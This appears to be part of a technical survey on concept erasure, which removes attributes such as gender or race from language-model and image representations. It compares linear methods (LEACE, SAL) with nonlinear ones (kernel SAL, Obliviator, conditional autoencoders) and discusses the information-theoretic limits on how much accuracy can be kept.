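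Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's yes-or-no answers can't be used to recover an attribute with two values, such as a binary gender label, if the representation is guarded against thresholded linear classifiers. A thresholded linear classifier draws a flat boundary and assigns one fixed probability to each side. Guessing gender from a yes-or-no answer uses one such boundary, so the guarantee already covers it.

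The theorem's condition is stricter than equal averages, and the four biographies do not meet it. A linear classifier that picks out the academic surgeons uses the same boundary as the 75% rule, so every biography it labels "yes" is a man's. LEACE guarantees equal averages, which is not enough to meet the condition.

A second result by Ravfogel and colleagues, which uses accuracy instead of the penalty, gives the two-point limit on the difference in "yes" rates for a linear probe with 51% accuracy. It requires equal numbers of men and women overall, but not within each profession.

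R-LACE, a method built by Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute while adjusting a projection to make that classifier fail. One test used it to remove gender, treated as a binary attribute, from BERT vectors of biographies, which were first compressed to 256 dimensions. After removal, linear probes were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the more common gender.

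They then built yes/no classifiers designed to reveal gender. On new biographies, the classifiers' outputs revealed less about gender than the original vectors did, but still revealed some, so R-LACE's protection did not fully carry over from the training data. The experiment doesn't test the theorem exactly, because R-LACE guards against ordinary logistic regressions and the researchers applied the thresholds afterwards.

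### Classifiers with more than two answers

A classifier with several answers chooses the highest of its linear scores. After linear removal, the scores themselves reveal nothing to a linear probe, but choosing the highest is not a linear step. For the four biographies, a classifier can use these weights:

- academic surgeon: (3, 3)
- professor: (−3, 3)
- teacher: (−3, −3)
- surgeon: (3, −3)

The biography at (1, 1) then scores 6 for academic surgeon, 0 for professor, −6 for teacher and 0 for surgeon. Softmax, the usual way to convert scores into probabilities, gives the right answer a probability of 99.5%. The other three biographies work the same way. Each answer therefore reveals the person's gender, although the classifier is linear in the usual sense and nobody trained it to predict gender.

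Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a linear classifier's answers can reveal the attribute almost completely, even when the representation is guarded against linear classifiers. Their theorem assumes that flat boundaries divide the space into regions and that everyone in a region belongs to the same group. Under that assumption, there is a linear classifier with one answer per region, and the V-information from its answers to the attribute approaches the full 1 bit as its weights grow. The theorem does not establish that real data has this structure or that ordinary training would find the classifier.

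The experiments address the first doubt. To recover gender, Ravfogel and colleagues trained two classifiers together on the same cleaned BERT vectors. The first gave each biography one of four to eight arbitrary labels, and the second guessed gender from the label alone. Together they amount to a neural network with four to eight hidden units. This nonlinear model is tiny by current standards, but it was enough to recover gender from vectors that had passed a linear test.

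An accurate recruiting tool's predictions reveal something about gender even though they are not chosen to, because many professions have more members of one gender. Someone who sees the prediction "nurse" can infer that the person is probably a woman. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of inference imputation, and it requires only the correct answer to the main task. A recruiter may consider it acceptable, since the tool exists to predict professions. A deployer can measure whether the predictions reveal more about gender than the true professions would.

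### Differences within one profession

Equal averages across the whole population do not imply equal averages among nurses or among surgeons, and can even require them to differ. Suppose 80 of 100 men are surgeons and 20 are nurses, while 20 of 100 women are surgeons and 80 are nurses. A linear score of 1 for every surgeon and 0 for every nurse contains no information about gender beyond what profession provides. But it averages 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, so it violates the guarantee of equal overall averages.

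Subtracting 0.3 from every man's score and adding 0.3 to every woman's brings both averages to 0.5. Nurses all scored 0 before this change, but male nurses now score −0.3 and female nurses 0.3. Someone who knows that a person is a nurse can now tell the person's gender from the score.

He and colleagues studied the case of two professions and two groups, men and women, where profession and gender are associated. They proved that if the representation is guarded overall, any linear score that differs on average between the professions must also differ on average between men and women within at least one profession.

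They found the effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. In their scenario, the hospital shares vectors of the images so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The researchers measured leakage by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image with a tube above a random image without one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

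After LEACE, a linear classifier that also knew the diagnosis reached an AUROC of 0.606 when it compared only patients with the same diagnosis. Part of this leak came from testing on new images. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they released, so that the overall guarantee held exactly, a small leak remained, with AUROCs of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. When the attackers included nonlinear classifiers, the AUROC on new images was 0.771.

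Using each person's true attribute during removal can make matters worse, as it did for the nurses. He and colleagues tested a method that subtracts the average difference between the groups from each vector according to the person's actual attribute. A neural network then detected chest tubes within diagnosis groups better than it had from the original vectors, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the encoder. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, gives a similar warning in *Oracle LEACE* about a version of the method that uses true labels. This version removes all linear information about the attribute but can increase what nonlinear models recover, so the group recommends ordinary LEACE for anyone who will train deep networks on the result.

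The true positive rate (TPR) gap also compares people within a profession, so guardedness across the whole dataset doesn't control it. On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to reduce the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the profession classifier on the cleaned vectors, the gap rose to 0.158. This reversed about two-thirds of the improvement, even though the linear guarantee still applied to the vectors.

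He et al. propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each class of the main task, without requiring them to be equal overall. On the released X-ray vectors, it lowered the linear classifier's AUROC to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups. The variant is closer to what a deployer needs if they want a small TPR gap, but it requires labels for both the task and the attribute, and He et al. tested it only on images.

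### Nonlinear classifiers on word vectors

Shao and colleagues tested SAL against nonlinear classifiers using GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 furthest towards "he" and the 7,500 furthest towards "she" on the line between the two words. They trained support vector machines, classifiers fitted to separate groups by the widest margin, to tell the two sets apart.

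After SAL removed two directions from the word vectors, linear classifiers' accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 50.2%, but nonlinear classifiers could still predict it after SAL had removed 30. The vectors' agreement with human judgements of word similarity stayed the same or rose by up to 0.02 on four standard tests.

The labels come from a straight line through the space, so the linear classifier was perfect at the start and this is an easy case for a linear method. Nonlinear classifiers succeeded even here, which counts against relying on SAL when an adversary can use them. Removing 30 directions is also less thorough than it sounds, because with two groups the cross-covariance has at most two directions of nonzero strength. At least 28 of the 30 had no measured covariance with gender, so there was no reason to expect removing them to help. A deployer who finds nonlinear leakage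 after SAL has removed those two directions cannot fix it by increasing k.

Newer encoders show the same pattern. He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors that four image encoders produced from celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. Akbari and colleagues also describe existing removal methods as vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries, a weakness that kernel, adversarial and autoencoder methods try to address.

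A nonlinear model that could still recover gender after linear removal will not necessarily use it for the main task. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues report that their linear method also reduced bias in deep nonlinear classifiers. Linear removal may therefore improve fairness even when its guarantee doesn't apply, though the deployer would have to confirm this on the system's actual decisions.

### When a linear guarantee is enough

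Speed is one reason to prefer linear removal. SAL and LEACE are both fast because they calculate their projections directly from averages and covariances, with no training run to tune or repeat. Belrose and colleagues found LEACE about 100 times faster than R-LACE. A deployer can therefore quickly redo the removal whenever the encoder or the data changes.

The guarantee also covers every linear predictor, including ones that nobody has trained yet, whereas tests with nonlinear probes provide evidence only about the probes tested. Linear leakage is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which a guarantee against all classifiers would need. Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the error in estimating V-information from a sample. For linear regression with bounded weights, the bound halves each time the sample size quadruples. Mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors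 with hundreds of coordinates.

Whether the guarantee is enough depends on how the deployer uses the cleaned vectors.

| Use of the cleaned vectors | Does a linear guarantee settle it? | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, compared by group average | Yes, on the data used for fitting | Group averages on new data |
| Linear score that selects the top few | No | Each group's share of the shortlist |
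| Linear classifier with two answers | Only if no flat boundary predicts the attribute | Rate of "yes" in each group |
| Linear classifier with many answers | No | How well the answers predict the attribute |
| Decisions compared within one class | No | The TPR gap |
| Neural network or outside recipient | No | Nonlinear leakage |

If a recruiting firm gives each applicant a linear suitability score and wants men and women to have the same average score, it can rely on LEACE, or on SAL with every covarying direction removed. If it interviews only the highest scorers, it also has to check the gender balance among them. For a firm that sorts applicants into 28 professions, linear removal is a useful first step but doesn't guarantee an unbiased result.

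Even where the guarantee applies, it is exact only for the texts used to fit the projection. Future texts will have slightly different averages, so some of the attribute remains linearly predictable. He and colleagues show that, when the attribute's signal is strong, the squared difference left between the groups (after rescaling) grows with the number of coordinates and is inversely proportional to the number of labelled examples. With BERT's 768 coordinates, a projection fitted on 5,000 labelled texts would leave a squared difference about ten times as large as one fitted on 50,000. SAL can be fitted with few labels, but a deployer who has few should expect a linear probe to score somewhat above chance on new texts, and should decide beforehand how much is acceptable.

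## What nonlinear removal protects against

A recruiting firm that replaces its linear classifier with a neural network and a hospital that sends vectors to a supplier both need protection against classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Researchers have tried to provide this protection by training an encoder against an adversary, by applying linear removal to a longer list of features, and by directly reducing the statistical dependence between vector and attribute. The newest methods reduce the accuracy of gender prediction on the biographies to within a few points of guessing, but none of them guarantees that the vectors it produces after ordinary training are free of the attribute.

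### Adversarial training

For adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg attached two small networks to an encoder for tweets: a classifier that predicts sentiment and an adversary that predicts race. The adversary's training minimises its own error, L_adv. The training of the encoder and the sentiment classifier minimises

L_task − λ·L_adv,

which rewards the encoder for the adversary's mistakes. The number λ sets the size of that reward. In practice, a layer between the encoder and the adversary passes vectors forward unchanged and multiplies the training signal on its way back by −λ. Each update then improves the adversary and pushes the encoder in the direction that makes the adversary worse.

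Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training on two tasks, predicting a tweet's sentiment and predicting whether it mentions another user once the user names are removed. In every experiment, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, the rate for guessing, but new attacker networks trained on the frozen encoder's output did better.

| Main task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary encoder | Attacker, adversarially trained encoder |
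|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age group | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed about half of the leakage of race and much less of the leakage of gender and age. On 166,000 tweets not used in training, the attacker for race and sentiment did even better, at 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the attributes only from its training tweets. It had not fully removed them even there, and attackers recovered them with 58% to 64% accuracy. Rare words may explain part of the leak, because the tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained less frequent words. These words probably received too few updates to lose their association with one group.

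Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries instead of one lowered the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could not learn the main task at all. When 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African-American English, one adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, but making that adversary larger raised it to as much as 69.4%.

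In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) qualify the findings for age and gender. They rebuilt the mention system and tested its attackers on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Without adversarial training, an attacker identified age group with 67.9% accuracy on tweets from the original collection but only 50% to 51% elsewhere. They concluded that the attackers had learned patterns specific to one sample. They did not retest race, and they accept that adversarial training can fail to remove bias.

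Whether such patterns matter depends on why the attribute is being removed. They are unlikely to bias decisions about new applicants. But a recipient who knows the attribute for some people in a shared dataset could use the patterns to infer it for the others.

### Removal in a kernel's feature space

In the four invented biographies that defeated linear removal, only the product of the two coordinates, surgery and research, reveals gender: it is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. Kernel methods in effect add such products to the vector and then apply linear removal to the longer list. For two coordinates, a degree-2 polynomial kernel uses the features

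x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂,

plus a constant, each with a fixed multiplier. A linear classifier on these features can draw curved boundaries in the original space.

BERT's 768 coordinates would give about 296,000 such features, and the widely used Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many. Kernel methods avoid writing them out. A kernel function takes two vectors and returns the dot product of their feature lists, which for degree 2 is simply K(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)². The kernel version of SAL from Shao and colleagues needs only these similarities:

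1. Compute the similarity of every pair of the n training texts, which gives an n × n matrix. Do the same for their attribute values.
2. Multiply the two matrices and find the top k eigenvectors of the product. They identify the directions in feature space that vary most with the attribute.
3. Drop those directions and describe each text by its position along the n − k that remain.

The matrices grow with the square of the number of texts, so Shao and colleagues used only 15,000 training texts per task. Training took about five hours on one processor.

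They tested the method on the word vectors that linear SAL had failed to protect from nonlinear classifiers. Before removal, classifiers using a polynomial and a Gaussian kernel predicted gender with 99.9% and 95.7% accuracy. After kernel SAL dropped two directions, the same kinds of classifier scored 44.5% and 50.2%. (A score of 44.5% is not quite harmless, since anyone who reverses the answers is right 55.5% of the time.)

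On biographies, the polynomial version reduced the TPR gap from 0.33 to 0.25 with no loss of accuracy. But with the Gaussian kernel, the gap widened from 0.23 to 0.31 after removal, while profession accuracy rose from 61% to 68%. Shao and colleagues suggest that dropping directions pruned an overly rich set of features, and they also saw significant overfitting.

Each of the word-vector tests used the same kernel as the removal. The four biographies show why another classifier may still recover gender. Kernel SAL finds that only x₁x₂ varies with gender and deletes it, but the cleaned list still contains x₁ and x₂, so a classifier can recover gender by multiplying them. The method protects against classifiers that are linear in the kernel's features, but a recipient can compute new features from the cleaned ones. Akbari and colleagues note that such removal would guarantee independence only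 if the kernel's features were roughly Gaussian, since zero covariance would then rule out other kinds of dependence.

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) confirmed that after linear removal, a kernel classifier could still predict gender from word and BERT vectors with over 99% accuracy. They extended R-LACE, a linear method that trains a projection against a classifier, to kernels. They also trained a network to imitate the projection's effect in feature space by turning each original vector into a cleaned one of the same length, which a deployed system needs if its later steps expect, say, 768 numbers. The kernel method stopped classifiers that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels recovered the information.

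A deployer could rely on kernel removal if every later classifier uses one known kernel, which is rare in practice.

### A measure of any dependence

Protection against every classifier requires the cleaned vector and the attribute to be statistically independent. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how far they are from independence. SAL's cross-covariance matrix has singular values that give the strength of each linear association. HSIC computes the same matrix in the feature spaces of two kernels, one for the vectors and one for the attribute, and adds up the squared singular values. For n texts, the estimate is

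HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(KHLH),

where K holds the similarities between vectors, L those between attribute values, and H subtracts averages.

If two equally common groups are coded +1 and −1 and the attribute's kernel is plain multiplication, HSIC is half the difference between the average similarity of two texts from the same group and the average similarity of two texts from different groups. In the four biographies, both averages are zero with the ordinary dot product, so HSIC is zero and fails to detect the dependence.

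A Gaussian kernel, exp(−¼‖x − x′‖²), gives a similarity of 1 to biographies at the same corner of the square, 0.37 at neighbouring corners and 0.14 at opposite corners. Same-gender pairs are at the same corner or at opposite corners, so their average similarity is 0.57. Different-gender pairs are always at neighbouring corners, so their similarity is 0.37. HSIC is therefore 0.10, and this nonzero value reveals the dependence.

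With suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, the HSIC of a whole population is zero only if the two variables are independent. A small estimate from a sample doesn't prove that the population value is zero.

### How Obliviator works

Akbari and colleagues built their method, Obliviator, around this criterion. Kernel SAL deletes covariance within a fixed set of features and leaves the rest. Obliviator instead measures the dependence that remains in the finished vector, including through any new features an adversary might compute from it. No formula solves this problem directly, so Obliviator approaches a solution by repeating two steps.

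The first step trains a small neural network that turns the current vector Xᵢ into a new vector Z. With S for the protected attribute, X for the original vector and Y for the main-task label, the training minimises

HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁·HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂·HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃·HSIC(Z, Y).

The first term removes the attribute, the others favor keeping useful information, and the weights τ set the balance. Deployers without main-task labels can leave out the last term. Keeping X and Xᵢ in the formula helps even when labels are available, because a weak clue to the profession may be easier to detect by comparison with the full vector than with the label.

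The second step searches for functions of Z that have no covariance with the attribute but vary strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y. An eigenvalue calculation ranks these functions, and the values of the highest-ranked ones become the input to the next round. This makes the remaining useful information easier for the next network to extract.

The repetition matters because when Akbari and colleagues trained a single network without the second step, gender and profession accuracy fell at first and then oscillated without reaching chance. The last few percentage points also take the longest to remove. On unmodified BERT vectors of biographies, without profession labels, Obliviator took 483 seconds to reduce gender prediction to chance, including 324 seconds to get there from 60% accuracy.

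### Earlier methods against stronger probes

Akbari and colleagues used the most accurate of ten nonlinear probes to compare Obliviator with INLP, kernel SAL, an adversarial method, and two methods that spread out the vectors within each group. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the main task, the best of these earlier methods left the probe's accuracy 12 points above chance for mention detection, 13 for sentiment and 14 for the biographies. On vectors from an unmodified BERT, the figures were 12, 9 and 8 points. Obliviator brought the probe's accuracy close to chance in all six cases.

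The choice of probe made a large difference. In one test, neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance from the output of a single, deeper removal network, while a support vector machine was around 80% accurate. After Akbari and colleagues compressed the vectors using Obliviator's second step, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The original output therefore still contained the gender information, which the first neural networks had failed to learn.

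*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that removal has to destroy information, but the two methods that spread vectors out learn invertible functions, which training makes only nearly non-invertible. The paper proposes learning a projection that makes the groups' distributions match, and it describes nonlinear removal as still largely an open problem.

### What changed the cost of removal

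Main-task labels helped Obliviator preserve accuracy, most clearly on the tweets. Sentiment and mention each have only two classes, so the signal Obliviator needs to keep is a small part of the vector and easy to lose without labels. The signal is stronger with 28 professions, and the labels made less difference there on unmodified BERT vectors.

The accuracy loss also depended on the language model. GPT-2 gave results much like BERT's, but a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion lost less profession accuracy. With profession labels, Akbari and colleagues report only a mild loss on DeepSeek even at full removal. They suggest that more capable models keep gender and profession more separate, so the loss partly reflects the model and not only the real-world link between gender and profession. Four models, all small by current standards, are weak evidence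 for such a trend, but a deployer who finds the loss too high has reason to try another encoder.

The sample used for removal had the largest effect. Akbari and colleagues varied the share of positive tweets that were in African-American English, with the opposite split among negative tweets. They ran Obliviator on DeepMoji vectors, without sentiment labels, until the accuracy of predicting race fell to 55%.

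| African-American English among positive tweets | Sentiment accuracy before removal | Sentiment accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The same level of protection reduced accuracy by less than one point on the even sample and by almost 15 points on the most uneven one. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates of HSIC. They say a skewed sample makes race and sentiment look more closely related than they are in the wider population, so the method removes sentiment along with race. Before accepting such a loss, a deployer should check whether the skew comes from the population or from how the data was collected.

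Removal made decisions more equal. For the biographies, the true positive rate (TPR) gap fell from 0.157 to 0.046 with BERT vectors and from 0.152 to 0.066 with DeepSeek vectors.

There is no proof that Obliviator's training reaches the best solution, or that its output is independent of the attribute. Akbari and colleagues did not test how errors in the attribute labels affect the method, which matters for anyone who infers gender from pronouns or race from neighbourhoods.

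### Rebuilding the original vector

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use HSIC only to remove the attribute and preserve everything else in a different way. Their method is a conditional autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns the original vector into a cleaned vector of 512 numbers. The decoder receives the cleaned vector and the person's true attribute value, and rebuilds the original from them. Training minimises

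average of ‖x − d(e(x), a)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(x), a),

where x is the original vector, a the attribute, e the encoder and d the decoder.

For Nancy Lee's biography, the decoder receives the cleaned vector of 512 numbers and the label "woman", and has to reproduce BERT's 768 numbers. The label supplies her gender, so the cleaned vector only needs to contain everything else, including the clues that she is a nurse. The deployer needs gender labels to train the system but not to use it, since the encoder works from the biography's vector alone. The removal doesn't use profession labels.

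The case for reconstruction rests on a short derivation. Let X be the original vector, A the attribute and Z the cleaned vector. The encoder computes Z from X, so A can add nothing to what X reveals about Z, and I(X; Z) equals I(X, A; Z). The chain rule splits the latter into I(A; Z) + I(X; Z | A). If Z is independent of A, the first part is zero, which leaves

I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A).

The data fixes H(X | A), the uncertainty about the original vector when only the attribute is known. The last term is the uncertainty that remains when both the cleaned vector Z and the attribute are known, as they are to the decoder. If the decoder can rebuild the original perfectly, this uncertainty is zero and Z retains as much information about the original as any vector independent of the attribute can.

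Obliviator preserves information by maximising HSIC, a kernel-based measure of dependence, between the original and cleaned vectors. However, HSIC can fall even when no information is lost. For example, multiplying every cleaned vector by a tiny number brings HSIC close to zero, although the multiplication can be reversed. Obliviator limits this problem by normalising its vectors, but Simai and colleagues argue that it can still favour information that suits the kernel.

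### What the theorem needs

The main theorem states that the cleaned vector keeps all the information that is separate from the attribute, and that no other vector independent of the attribute keeps more. It rests on three conditions:

- The original vector is an exact, reversible combination of the attribute and some remaining content, and the two are independent of each other.
- The decoder rebuilds the original without error.
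- The cleaned vector is independent of the attribute in the whole population, not just in the training sample.

The theorem's last condition is that the attribute is gone, so the theorem proves only that removal need not waste information and leaves open whether training achieves removal.

Real biographies violate the first condition if profession is part of the remaining content, because nurses are more often women and surgeons more often men. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually increased the dependence between the attribute and one of three content variables. Throughout, a probe could predict the attribute from the cleaned vector no better than chance. The vector kept almost all the information about the two unrelated variables, but lost more about the third as its dependence on the attribute grew.

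Even when every condition holds, main-task accuracy can fall. In the four biographies, the cleaned vector could record only whether the text mentions surgery. This is independent of gender, and a decoder that is also given the gender can recover whether the text mentions research. The vector meets the theorem's definition of perfect, but it does not distinguish a surgeon from an academic surgeon, and profession accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

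When reconstruction is imperfect, a second result limits the damage to the remaining content. The average squared error in recovering that content is at most L² times the average squared reconstruction error, where L measures how sharply small changes in the original vector can alter the recovered content. Simai and colleagues do not prove a matching limit on leakage when independence is only approximate. They state that training on finite data may not reach the ideal conditions, so a deployer has to test how much of the attribute is left.

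### Accuracy near chance

Always guessing "man" is right for 53.7% of the biographies. The table compares the autoencoder with Obliviator at roughly equal gender accuracy. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% to 61% |
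| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | about 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | about 50% to 70% |
| Llama | about 63% | about 81% | about 66% to 74% |

Profession accuracy with BERT was 80.5% before removal. The autoencoder lowered it by about 6 points, while Obliviator lowered it by about 20 or more. On the tweets, the autoencoder matched the labelled version of Obliviator for mention detection and beat it for sentiment when leakage was low. With Llama, gender accuracy was still more than nine points above guessing, so those results are less impressive than they look.

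The comparison reports each method's best of five training runs, judged by main-task accuracy minus attribute accuracy, so a deployer who trains once should expect somewhat worse results. The DeepSeek results also fit poorly with Akbari and colleagues' account of a mild loss, since accuracy with Obliviator was at best about 70% here, against about 85% before removal. Differences in probes and settings may explain part of this discrepancy, but they are unlikely to explain all of the large advantage in profession accuracy on BERT.

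Simai and colleagues also report that their method trains faster, taking about 549 seconds on BERT biographies compared with 1,506 seconds for 15 rounds of Obliviator. Akbari and colleagues timed their own full run at 483 seconds on an older processor, so the speed advantage is less certain.

### The dependence that remains

Other probes found more leakage in some of the autoencoder's vectors. In the mention data, where guessing race is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network reached 52.9% and a support vector machine 56.0%. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each text the label of the most similar ones, reached 57.3%. On the biographies, the best of these three probes scored 3.1 points above guessing.

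Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly on the tweets, using data held out from training. They computed HSIC between the cleaned vectors and race, then shuffled the race labels 500 times, recomputing it each time. If the real value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones, the vectors and race are probably not independent. With a 5% threshold, about one test in 20 would indicate dependence even if none remained.

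| Tweets in each test | Dependence detected, mention data | Dependence detected, sentiment data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The original BERT vectors failed all 20 tests at every size. Removal reduced HSIC at least 67-fold but left some dependence, which took thousands of tweets to detect. A deployer who tests on 1,000 texts could easily conclude that the attribute is gone. A recipient with 5,000 labelled texts would have a good chance of detecting a trace of it, though they may not be able to infer much about any one person.

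### Converted vectors and reversible changes

Given Nancy's cleaned vector and the label "man", the decoder can also produce a 768-number vector resembling that of a man with the same background. A profession classifier trained on the original BERT vectors still scored 78.2% on biographies converted from female to male, so the conversion may suit a service that cannot retrain its classifier.

Conversion can't replace removal when the goal is privacy. Simai and colleagues converted the internal vectors of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, to the opposite gender. The model then favoured words of the new gender in 99.2% of cases, but newly trained probes still identified the original gender with 63.3% accuracy, down from 78.1% before conversion.

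Another experiment shows the danger of reversible changes. Simai and colleagues took vectors that Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, computed from equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts. Probes told the two apart with 86.8% accuracy. Adjusting the vectors' averages and covariances lowered this to 71.3%, but it rose to 84.9% when an adversary who knew the adjustment undid it. Accuracy was 77.1% on vectors converted by the autoencoder, and an adversary could not reverse the conversion because it had passed each vector through only 512 numbers. The autoencoder therefore protected better against an adversary who knew the method, even though the adjustment did better in the ordinary test.

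## Why removal costs accuracy

So far, the accuracy lost to removal has ranged from nothing to more than 20 points. Some of that loss comes from the data, because knowing a person's gender or race can help predict the right answer. The rest comes from the method or the sample used to fit it, and a deployer can often avoid it.

### Entanglement

Entanglement is overlap between the information that predicts the protected attribute and the information the main task needs. Avitan (2026) points out in *MANCE* that a representation encodes many properties that correlate with the one being removed, so removing it risks damaging the others. For example, a mention of an operating theatre suggests that a biography describes a surgeon. If most surgeons in the data are men, it also suggests a man, so a method that aims only to remove gender may remove this evidence of occupation too.

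A small example shows how this lowers accuracy. Suppose 80% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 20% are nurses, while the figures for women are reversed. Each representation has two coordinates. The first is gender (+1 for men, −1 for women). The second is profession (+1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, since real biographies are often vague. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate predicts profession correctly 97.7% of the time.

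Both coordinates vary with gender, so the covariance direction is (1, 0.6). SAL removes this direction, leaving one number proportional to the second coordinate minus 0.6 times the first.

| Person | Share of the data | Average score before removal | Average score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Female nurse | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
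| Male nurse | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |

Without random error, a boundary at zero would still separate the professions. But removal leaves 80% of the people much closer to that boundary, so accuracy falls to 83%. If men and women were equally likely to be surgeons, the covariance direction would be (1, 0) and removal would not reduce accuracy.

In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried to protect task information with SPLICE, a method that removes the same directions as SAL and LEACE but leaves the covariance between the representation and the main-task label unchanged. They tested it on biographies of professors and non-professors, using training sets with increasingly strong links between gender and profession. As the link grew stronger, SPLICE became more accurate than SAL and LEACE on test data without the link.

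They also proved that this advantage disappears if the deployer retrains a linear classifier with no penalty on large weights. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE then lead to identical predictions, because the directions removed determine how much linear information about the task is lost. In the example above, switching from SAL to LEACE or SPLICE would leave accuracy at 83%. The choice of method matters when training penalises large weights, as in the professor experiment, or when nobody retrains the last layer.

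### How much information can survive

Perfect removal, which stops every possible classifier, has a limit that no method can beat. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states it as

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where X is the original representation, Z the cleaned one and A the attribute. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the original representation that remains once the attribute is known. Since H(X) − H(X | A) = I(X; A), perfect removal discards at least as many bits as the representation contained about the attribute.

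A cleaned vector can keep as many bits as the limit allows and still be useless for predicting profession. In the example of the surgeons and nurses, without the random error, there are only four possible vectors, and 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain once gender is known. One way to keep all 0.72 bits is to give male surgeons and female nurses one shared vector, and male nurses and female surgeons another. The cleaned vector then records only whether someone's profession is typical for their gender. Each gender is split 80 to 20 between the two vectors, so they give no information about gender. But half the people with each vector are surgeons, so they give no information about profession either.

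This helps explain why a method without access to the main-task labels may reduce accuracy more, as Akbari and colleagues found with Obliviator. Such a method can preserve as much information as possible and still remove the part the deployer needs.

A deployer who accepts some leakage can keep more information. To keep u bits, a method must leak at least u − H(X | A) bits about the attribute. In the example, keeping 1.22 bits would mean leaking at least 0.5 bits.

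*Fundamental Limits* also uses artificial data to compare methods with the limit. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information, but the attribute could still be recovered. Two nonlinear methods removed the attribute along with much of the other information. The paper's own method reached the limit when the groups' distributions matched after relabelling the vectors, as they do in the example. Otherwise, it still removed the attribute completely but fell short of the limit.

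### When the attribute determines the answer

A second bound concerns the main task itself. With Y for the main-task label, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved that

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A).

The useful information in the cleaned vector is at most the leakage plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. A short argument shows why. The vector reveals at least as much about the label and the attribute together as about the label alone, so

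I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A, Y) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y | A),

and the last term cannot exceed H(Y | A).

If every man in the data is a surgeon and every woman a nurse, then H(Y | A), the uncertainty about occupation once gender is known, is zero. The representation therefore can't contain more information about occupation than it leaks about gender. If it leaks nothing about gender, a classifier using it can't predict occupation better than guessing.

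Li and colleagues tested this extreme case on photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, and the protected attribute was sex. They deleted every blond man and every woman with other hair from the training set, which left 89,754 images in which all the women were blond and none of the men were. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and hair colour, an ordinary classifier scored 66.1%. Six removal methods scored between 63.2% and 66.8%, and none reduced the estimated information about sex by more than 3.5%.

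They found the same problem when predicting income from census records. No method reduced the information about sex, and accuracy on a balanced test set stayed between 50.1% and 50.8%. The ordinary classifier was right only 1.2% of the time for people who did not fit the pattern in the training data.

A method can satisfy the bound by losing either accuracy or protection, and these methods mostly lost protection. Li and colleagues think this is because the training objectives put more weight on accuracy. A deployer who checked only accuracy on equally skewed data might see no loss and wrongly conclude that the removal had worked.

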